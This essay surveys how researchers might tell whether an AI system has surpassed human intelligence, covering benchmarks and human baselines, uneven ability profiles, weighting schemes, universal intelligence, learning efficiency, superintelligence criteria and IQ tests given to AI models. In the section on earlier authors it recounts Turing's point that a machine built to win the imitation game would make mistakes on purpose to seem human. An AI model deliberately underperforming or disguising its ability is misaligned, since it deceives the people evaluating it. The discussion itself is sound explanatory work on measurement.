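# How anyone could tell that an AI system has surpassed human intelligence

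## What it means to say that an AI is smarter than humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems still fail at some work that most adults find easy, but they can now do some intellectual work that no person has managed. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

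In the same month, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 2,876 questions about pictures. It included a question only if three people, working separately, had all answered it correctly. One question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 in three tries. It got at least one of three tries right on only 27.5% of the counting questions, and none of the other seven models did better.

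Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered easily, so that figure describes the hard questions that were left, not counting in general. They also kept only questions that people had got right, which is why people's record was perfect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) scored people separately. On 85 picture puzzles that involve counting regions, tracing ropes and matching shapes, three participants averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models, solved 3.5%, and agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. This gap did not come from selecting questions that people had already got right, though these were the models of mid-2026 and newer ones may do better.

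Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. In people, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, so anyone who met the prover of the Riemann hypothesis would assume that this person could also count rings. The same inference fails with AI, so a capability profile, which lists a system's score on each ability without adding the scores up, describes the system more accurately.

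An AI's profile looks jagged because people are the standard of comparison, and a human profile would look jagged if AI were the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that humans are uneven too, since their reasoning is adaptable but their skulls limit how much they can store.

### Which people, which tasks, which machine

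"Smarter than humans" leaves most terms of the comparison unspecified, and the choice of people alone can reverse the result. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, normally based on an answer key (the answers known to be right). The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reaches on the same tasks under stated conditions.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of short unfamiliar games, shows how much a comparison between AI and humans depends on which humans are chosen. It scores players on how few actions they need. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replaced that with the median player, because a single unusually efficient run could otherwise set the baseline. This changed the meaning of "better than the human baseline" without any change in the AI systems.

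*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. This is a sensible way to compare a machine with typical people, but a comparison with the best expert requires finding that expert, since a sample of a thousand adults will almost certainly contain no leading number theorist. Comparing a machine with a large organisation is different again, because the organisation's members divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. On the single task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, the machine outperformed the whole mathematics profession.

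The choice of tasks matters as much. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, refers to "most economically valuable work", and counting rings hardly matters by that standard. Burnell and colleagues start from psychology and name ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. By their list, no matter what a system can prove, it has a weakness in perception if it cannot count what it sees.

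Whether an AI is smarter than humans also depends on what counts as being able to do a task. Suppose a model answers the same question six times and gets it right five times, and four of the six answers are picked at random. At least one of the four must be right, so the model gets 100% on a score that requires only one success. But only 5 of the 15 possible picks contain four right answers, so it gets 33% on a score that requires success every time. Kelly and colleagues report both kinds of score, and argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The ceiling might matter to someone choosing a research assistant, but not to someone choosing an air traffic controller.

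"AI" can refer to a model or a system. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the model's tools, memory and surrounding software, often called a harness. The distinction matters because, on the puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, agents that could run code did several times better than any model alone. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes a harness that carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next and compresses long histories, so that the model can reuse its earlier work. A score obtained with that harness measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

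Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the whole system. They acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent on picking up a calculator, and that a test of memory for historical events stops testing memory once the system can search the web. They argue that the people in the baseline should at least have the same tools. The Riemann proof is an even more awkward case. According to Alpöge, whom the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, the mathematician guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. So, strictly, it was an AI working with a mathematician that beat every mathematician.

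### Four crossings

Once the people, the tasks and the machine are settled, "AI has surpassed us" turns out to cover at least four different events.

| Crossing | Compared with | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Better at one task | Whichever people the claim names, up to everyone | One |
| At least the median human on every ability | The middle adult, taken separately for each ability | The whole range of human mental abilities |
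| Better than the best expert in each field | The leading specialist of each field | Every field of expertise |
| Better than large groups of experts | A company, laboratory or profession working together | Projects too large for one mind |

Machines have been better than people at single tasks since the first mechanical calculators, but nobody thought calculators were more intelligent than people. A machine outperforming people is interesting only when the task seemed to need general intelligence, and people then argue about whether it does.

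Matching the median human on every ability is a demanding standard, because a single weak ability is enough to fail it. Most people would fail it too. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). People's abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it cannot exceed one half. Burnell and colleagues also describe a stricter profile, in which a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties and so matches almost anyone in the sample. Even that falls short of the best experts, who are unlikely to be in the sample.

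No human has ever outperformed the best experts in every field, since the best chemist is not also the best litigator. An AI system that outperformed each of these experts would still not necessarily outperform large groups of them. A pharmaceutical company, for example, can run a hundred lines of work at once and have one department check another. But an AI system may also consist of thousands of copies of a model working together, and comparing such a system with a single expert would be unfair.

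Because AI abilities are jagged, a system might not make the crossings in the table in the order listed. It could surpass the leading specialist in every academic and professional field while remaining worse than the median adult at counting objects in a photograph. Whether to call that system smarter than humans is partly a choice about words, but whether it could do most of the world's scientific research is a factual question, and the answer might well be yes.

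### What earlier authors had in mind

The best-known proposals differ mainly in which threshold they describe. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing suggested an imitation game. In the form that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The game tests whether a machine resembles a human, which can differ from whether it surpasses one. Turing recognized that a machine that answered arithmetic problems with perfect accuracy would give itself away, so a machine built to win would make mistakes on purpose.

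Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good set a higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to far outperform even the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines might start the same process even if it was still bad at many other things and so did not meet Good's definition.

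The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can work with general knowledge. Shane Legg came up with the same term independently in 2001, for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing, according to a paper Legg co-wrote with Burnell and others. The book defines AGI by self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems, without mentioning people. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans. AGI now commonly means AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, but authors still differ on which human and which tasks, so those who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived did not all mean the same thing.

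The usual word for intelligence beyond the human level is superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". The word "virtually" allows a few gaps, so a system with uneven abilities could still qualify, but the definition doesn't specify which humans to compare it with. Bostrom's earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), specified the best human brains in practically every field.

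These standards have changed over time. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever a machine masters a skill thought to require real intelligence, people reclassify that skill as mechanical. People may also have chosen a task because only a generally capable human could do it, then learned from a machine that it doesn't require general capability. Both probably happen. A claim that an AI is smarter than humans is much easier to assess if its author specifies the people, the tasks and the machine before the result comes in.

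### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test for any of these crossings can give a false alarm, indicating that a machine has surpassed people when it has not, or it can miss a real crossing. Most criticism of AI testing has concerned false alarms, and The Yale Review describes several ways in which they arise. The test questions, or near copies of them, may have been in a model's training data, so that the model recalls answers a person would have to work out. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. One network learned to judge photographs of skin lesions partly by whether they contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Finally, tests written for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine, such as the bar exam's assumption that no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet.

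Misses, where a test understates a model's ability, have had less attention, although some are easy to produce. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks in a task's format can lower a score as well as raise it. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because they think a model ought not to refuse simple, harmless questions. As a result, when a company's safety filter blocks an answer, the model scores as though it could not do the task. This scoring is fair for measuring usefulness but less so for measuring ability. *HumanSightBench* and *Humanity's First Exam* also both select for questions that at least some models get wrong, which helps to find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

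Scoring that guards against overrating a model tends to increase the risk of underrating it. Kelly and colleagues' strictest score passes a model on a group of four related questions only if it answers each question correctly all four times, so a model will rarely pass by luck. But their human volunteers answered only one question from each group, and only once, so nobody knows how many people would get all sixteen answers right. Comparing the model's strict score with the volunteers' ordinary one could make the model look worse than people when it is more reliable.

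The answer key can also keep a test from detecting greater ability, and this problem is harder to fix because someone has to know the right answers to write the key. A system that knows more than the people who wrote the key can at best match their answers, so its score looks the same as that of a system that knows only as much as they do. Where the key is wrong, a system loses a point for giving a better answer.

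## Can uneven abilities be ranked on a single scale?

Even if every test were free of these faults and gave a correct score for a person and a machine on each ability, researchers would still have to decide how to compare the two lists of scores. This would be easy if the machine scored higher on every ability. But current AI systems score higher than people on some abilities and lower on others, so an overall verdict depends on how much each ability counts.

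### Comparisons that need no weights

One performer dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 on both mathematics and visual perception. A machine that scores 6 on mathematics and 5 on perception dominates this person, and its overall score will be at least as high however much weight each ability is given. If a machine scores 9 on mathematics and 2 on perception, neither dominates the other, so dominance does not rank them.

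The longer the list of abilities, the more pairs go unranked, for the same reason that few people are above the median at everything. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which makes it more common for one person to be at least as good as another at everything on the list. When an AI is compared with a person, knowing which is better at one ability tells us much less about which is better at the rest.

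AI systems are easier to rank against each other than against humans. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a group of AI systems and found that their profiles differed in level but had much the same shape. Language, memory for facts and social cognition were generally among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. When two profiles have the same shape and one is higher, the higher one is ahead on all or nearly all abilities. A ranking of AI models can therefore be fairly uncontroversial, even though adding a human to it would cause disagreement.

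Measurement error makes dominance harder to establish. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty around each ability score, partly because an AI system can get very different results when it repeats the same complex task. Suppose that a machine really is better than a person at ten abilities, and that each measurement has a 95% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, all ten measurements will favour the machine only about 60% of the time, so a rule that required it to score higher on every ability would miss its superiority about 40% of the time.

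Dominance also depends on which tasks are on the list. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if the list includes every task that a computer program could set, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, the proof constructs a task that leads both of them to that point, then rewards one forever for what it does there and gives the other nothing. Even a very foolish agent can beat a very clever one at such a task. A sensible test of intelligence would leave these tasks out, but doing so requires deciding which tasks matter.

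### Weights, units and averages

The usual way to rank a pair that dominance leaves unranked is to multiply each score by a weight for that ability and add the results. With equal weights, the machine that scores 9 on mathematics and 2 on perception gets 5.5 and ranks above the person, who scores 5 on both. With a weight of 0.4 on mathematics and 0.6 on perception, the machine gets 4.8 and ranks below the person. The machine is ahead whenever mathematics gets more than three sevenths of the weight, or about 43%.

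The units of the scores can have the same effect as the weights. If the perception test had been marked out of 100, the person would have scored 50 on it and the machine 20. A simple average would then give the person 27.5 and the machine 14.5. When raw scores are averaged, the choice of units amounts to a claim about the nature of intelligence, even though nobody who marks a test out of 100 intends to make one.

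The type of average matters too. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, penalises unevenness. It gives the person 5 and the machine about 4.2, so the person ranks higher even with equal weights and the original units. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied both to the same ten ability scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and got 58% from the ordinary average and 16% from the geometric mean.

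Fourati prefers the stricter averages because a weak ability can hold back the others, as when poor memory limits what someone can reason about. This argument is good for tasks that need all the abilities at once but weaker for tasks that can be divided up, since a system that cannot count the rings in a picture can still prove theorems while someone else does the counting.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies represent AI capabilities, shows that the choice of scale can affect a finding. It ranked models by an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. When the audit repeated its analysis with other scales, one of its hypotheses held up on the ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of AI answers, but not on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch warns that a specialised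 model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

### Is every weighting arbitrary?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no way of combining the scores is better founded than all its rivals. Someone trying to build the best possible scale, they say, would have to sort all mental work into types, decide how much each type counts, score a system on every type and combine the scores, perhaps with a rule that a severe weakness lowers the total. Each step could reasonably be done differently. If one scale rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, they argue, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

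The argument could fail if general intelligence were a single thing that drove performance everywhere. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree despite using different liquids, because temperature is a single thing. Well-made intelligence scales would likewise tend to agree, and the right weights would be those that tracked general intelligence best. The main evidence for a single ability is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this reveals a unified ability even in people. They point out that working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but that it isn't at all clear that this uses the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. The case is weaker still for AI, because models of the same generation can find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance,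 and fail to count rings.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes weighting abilities by how central research has found them to be to human intelligence, stating the weights openly, and checking how much the result changes under other weights. Weights based on human intelligence reflect how abilities fit together in a human mind, so they are a strange choice for comparing people with something else. But checking other weights is useful because it shows which rankings depend on the choice of weights.

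Some rankings easily survive this check. If one performer scores at least as high as another on every ability and higher on at least one, no set of weights can reverse their order. Suppose instead that a machine scores 40 on mathematics, on a scale with no upper limit, and 4 on perception, while a person scores 5 on both. The machine has the higher weighted average unless perception carries more than about 97% of the weight. It also has the higher geometric mean, about 12.6 to 5. The person comes out ahead only under a rule that penalizes low scores very heavily, such as counting only the worst score.

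With longer lists of abilities, the ranking also depends on the weights. If a machine leads by three points on nine abilities and trails by three points on the tenth, it is ahead overall if the tenth carries less than half the weight. These examples assume that the size of a score is meaningful. A score of 40 is eight times as good as a score of 5 if the scores count problems solved per hour, but not necessarily if they come from an exam.

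Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness. By the same reasoning, a future system could be broader and more capable than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument does rule out precise statements, such as that an AI is 1.3 times as intelligent as a human, and confident verdicts in close cases. It also gives a good reason not to judge a system by a single result. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. One bizarre mistake or one brilliant test score likewise proves little about an AI system's other abilities.

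*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not settle whether AGI has arrived until people agree on what to count. It compares five families of measurement, including ones based on task output, economic substitution and learning efficiency. No family does best on every criterion, and the paper presents the results as profiles rather than adding them up.

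### Weighting every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to include all tasks instead of choosing among them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, concluded that these shared the idea of an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

The formula describes an agent, which can be anything that acts, and its environment. At each step the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. It seems to Legg and Hutter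 that any game, problem or test can be put in this form.

They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses its next action given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, including its rule for giving rewards |
| E | Every environment that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
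| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence: its expected rewards, multiplied by the weights and added up |

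An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

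The definition matches common sense in some cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that remembers which actions were rewarded scores higher. But Legg and Hutter thought people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. By this definition, some machines may have surpassed people before 2007.

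Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out the length of the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it from a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

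Even an exact score would depend heavily on the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. Two agents might differ enormously in their ability to do chemistry or run a company and still have nearly the same score, because describing a laboratory or a market takes far more than 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

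A more serious problem is that an environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, since the same environment may need a long program in one language and a short one in another. Similarly, "a game of cricket" is a sufficient description for someone who knows cricket, but anyone else would need several pages. Legg and Hutter therefore had to pick a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Switching between any two machines can change the complexities only by a limited amount, but the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a 10-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold.

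Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. Such a machine uses a language in which an extremely short program describes an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from the favoured agent's behaviour. This environment has nearly all the weight, so other agents score almost nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to propose, was "entirely subjective".

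The languages used in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which may well be true. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that its programs be easy to translate into some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. The same problem arose with Model X and Model Y, except that Model Y has to be very odd before a machine that does nothing ranks above one that can learn. An agent that outscored another on every reasonably simple reference machine would have a strong claim to be more intelligent, even without a unique score.

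### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks including every possible task was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any two problem-solvers do equally well on an equally weighted average of every possible problem. One can only be better than another over a limited range of problems, which Chollet calls a scope. He thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

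Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking, too, is general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one.

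Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills within a given scope of tasks. He argues that performance alone is a poor guide because developers can raise it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited training data. His measure therefore accounts for a system's starting knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the test situations differ from those it learned from. If two beginners with the same background practise an unfamiliar game for ten hours, the one who plays better at the end is the more intelligent. A machine that plays better than both after a million practice games is more skilled, but by this definition it may be less intelligent.

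AI could therefore surpass people in skill but not in learning, or the reverse. The amount of training an AI needed matters little for judging whether it could design a new drug, but its ability to learn matters for predicting how it would cope with a situation nobody had prepared it for.

Chollet's definition still needs weights, because it includes a value for each task, and he says openly that these values are subjective. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that the mathematical version also depends on the choice of programming language. Chollet measures how hard it is to generalise from training to a test as a ratio of two program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the best solution to the training situations into a solution to the test, and the denominator is the length of the shortest solution to the test from scratch. Suppose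 these lengths are 1 and 100, so that the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million units longer, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty rises to almost 1, which moves the same task from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. Gurevich does not think this damages Chollet's main idea, which doesn't really rest on the formula.

A newer proposal keeps the emphasis on learning but drops people as the standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, define superhuman adaptable intelligence as AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast the system picks up new skills. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition sets an impossible goal, since no system with finite resources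 could do well at everything. They also object to Chollet calling human intelligence general, which they think is true only in a limited sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said this kind of criticism confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains don't have enough of any of these.

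Speed of learning does not produce a single scale either, although it is easier to measure than everything a system can do, and tasks invented after the system's training test it fairly. A system might learn new board games quickly and new ways of folding laundry slowly, so learning speeds can be as uneven as skills. The result also depends on whether speed is measured in hours or in examples. A program that learns a game by playing a million practice games overnight needs little time but many examples. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so someone still has to decide which tasks count.

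### Measuring the unevenness itself

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a numerical measure of how uneven a system's abilities are, rather than how high they are. They first convert each score into a z-score by subtracting the average human score and dividing by the standard deviation, which describes how widely human scores spread around the average. A z-score of 1 means the system is one standard deviation above the human average. This solves the problem of units, because marking a test out of 100 rather than 10 doesn't change the z-score.

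They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score (z-score) | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
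| Gemini 3 Pro: score (z-score) | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within the top 3% in mathematics and the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's z-scores, which for two tests is half the difference between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, so its index is about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index is 0.91. The newer model improved on both tests but more in visual reasoning, so its abilities are more even.

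The index cannot show whether a system has surpassed people. A system that is one standard deviation below the human average at everything has an index of 0, and so does a system that is two standard deviations above it at everything. The separate z-scores are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average on visual reasoning and above it on the other test, so it was ahead of the average person in the baseline unless visual reasoning carried more than about two thirds of the total weight. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tests, so it was ahead whatever the weights.

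This comparison is flawed because Morris and colleagues describe the people in the mathematics baseline as experts but those in the visual baseline simply as people. They offer the numbers to illustrate the method, not to measure the two models.

Z-scores also work poorly where people's scores hardly differ. People had a perfect record by design on the picture questions of Su and colleagues, so human scores have no spread and calculating a z-score would mean dividing by zero. The same happens with a task that everyone fails. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores, so that in their example anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, though 3 is close to the 99.9th percentile of people.

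Clipping keeps one extreme result from dominating the index, but it also hides how far ahead a system is. Suppose one system has z-scores of 3 and 3, and another has 10 and 50. After clipping, both have an average of 3 and an index of 0. Without clipping, the second has an average of 30 and an index of 20. The clipped profile can show that a system is better than nearly everyone in the baseline, but it cannot distinguish a very good human performance from one far beyond any human.

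The tests may impose an even lower limit. AIME has 15 questions with one point each, so a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.5. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives about 1.6. However intelligent it was, a system that made no mistakes on either test would be about two standard deviations above the human average, with a jaggedness index of 0.47. The remaining unevenness would come from the difference between the two tests' maximum z-scores.

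### Better than ten thousand experts

Measuring how far a system has surpassed people requires stronger opponents than one person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes large groups of people. Legg and Hutter are among its authors, and the paper cites their formula for the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, but it does not use the formula's score literally. Its two criteria for artificial superintelligence (ASI) both refer to people.

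By the paper's main criterion, a superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It would also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The criterion specifies a date because better technology makes people more capable. If the experts could use any technology, they could in principle build a superintelligent AI to solve the problem, and no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would not be enough to build one starting from 2010 technology.

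This must be true of virtually all tasks that matter to people, so the criterion, like Bostrom's definition, is a form of dominance that allows a few exceptions. The human benchmark for each task is the best result that any group chosen from the whole human population could achieve, whether that group is a crowd or one person.

This criterion can only be checked indirectly, because nobody is going to assemble ten thousand experts and have them work without modern computers. Some problems allow an indirect check because whole research fields have worked on them for much longer than ten years. An AI system that solves one of these problems has done something that a comparable human effort failed to do. Most tasks have not received that much work. If a large group would have completed a task in eight years but nobody paid for it, there is no human result to compare with the AI system's.

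Genewein and colleagues call their other criterion "human obsolescence". A system meets it if it performs virtually the same alone as it does when working with a large group of people. This requires no human baseline, since the system is compared only with itself, with and without help. The criterion is also sensitive to jaggedness. If the machine that scores 9 on mathematics and 2 on perception left perception to the person who scores 5, the two together could reach 9 and 5, so the person would not be obsolete. The same is true of the machine that scores 40 and 4, even though it beats the person under almost any weighting.

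Comparing a human-machine team with the machine alone is practical on a small scale, and chess players have tried it in contests where people team up with chess programs. The comparison can understate or overstate what people contribute. A team may do no better than the machine alone because it cannot tell when the person is right, which would make people look obsolete too early. Or the team may do better only because the machine ran out of time and people did some of the work, even if the machine is better at every part of it.

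Genewein and colleagues keep to the criterion of beating large groups of experts, partly because human obsolescence may be a much higher bar. People who work with AI become more capable as it improves, so they might still contribute something long after the system had overtaken any group working without it. The word "obsolescence" could also be misread as meaning that people are no longer needed. Even if they could no longer improve a system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

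## Intelligence tests made for people

People's abilities are uneven too, but psychologists have summed them up in a single number, the intelligence quotient (IQ), for more than a century. It is based on an hour or two of word questions, puzzles and memory tasks. News outlets now publish IQ scores for AI models. A Taiwanese news report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！* (2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a score of 136, higher than 99% of people.

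A score of 136 could mean that a model is more intelligent than 99% of people, or only better than them at one kind of puzzle. Psychologists have good reasons to draw the broader conclusion when a person gets that score, but most of those reasons don't apply to a machine.

### A rank among people

Test makers give an IQ test to a sample of perhaps a few thousand people, rank the results, and convert each rank to a score so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ is therefore a rank within a population. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and ranks above about 98% of people. This doesn't make them 30% more intelligent than the average person, or twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 65.

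| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

Of the little over eight billion people in the world, only about eight would have an IQ of 190 or more, and probably nobody would have an IQ of 200. A sample of 2,000 people will contain about three with an IQ of at least 145 and most likely none with 160, so test makers can only extrapolate to higher scores. Because an IQ reflects a person's rank among other people, the IQ of a system far beyond every human would show that it ranked first but not how far ahead it was.

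Intelligence tests usually have too few hard questions to distinguish between the most capable people. The Chinese news portal 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！* (2026) reported in September that an AI had answered every question on a Mensa test correctly, which gave it the maximum score of 151. The test could not distinguish this AI from a much more capable one, because both would score 151.

### What AI systems have scored

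Researchers gave IQ tests to machines before today's chatbots existed. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part of a test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a system built on a database of everyday facts. The system did best on vocabulary and on finding similarities, and worst on comprehension and on guessing words from clues. Because the results varied so much across these tasks, the researchers warned that the scores did not show that the system had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

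The first difficulty in giving IQ tests to language models was that many of the puzzles are pictures. *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post from 2024, reports that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle but misread the image. To separate reasoning errors from visual ones, the tester described all 35 puzzles of the Mensa Norway test in words, precisely enough that a blind person could in principle draw them. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers, for an estimated IQ of 85. This was a reasonable way to study the model's reasoning, but the people whose scores set the test's norms had to identify the shapes and their positions themselves. The model did an easier task, or at least a different one, so its score doesn't really show how it ranks among them.

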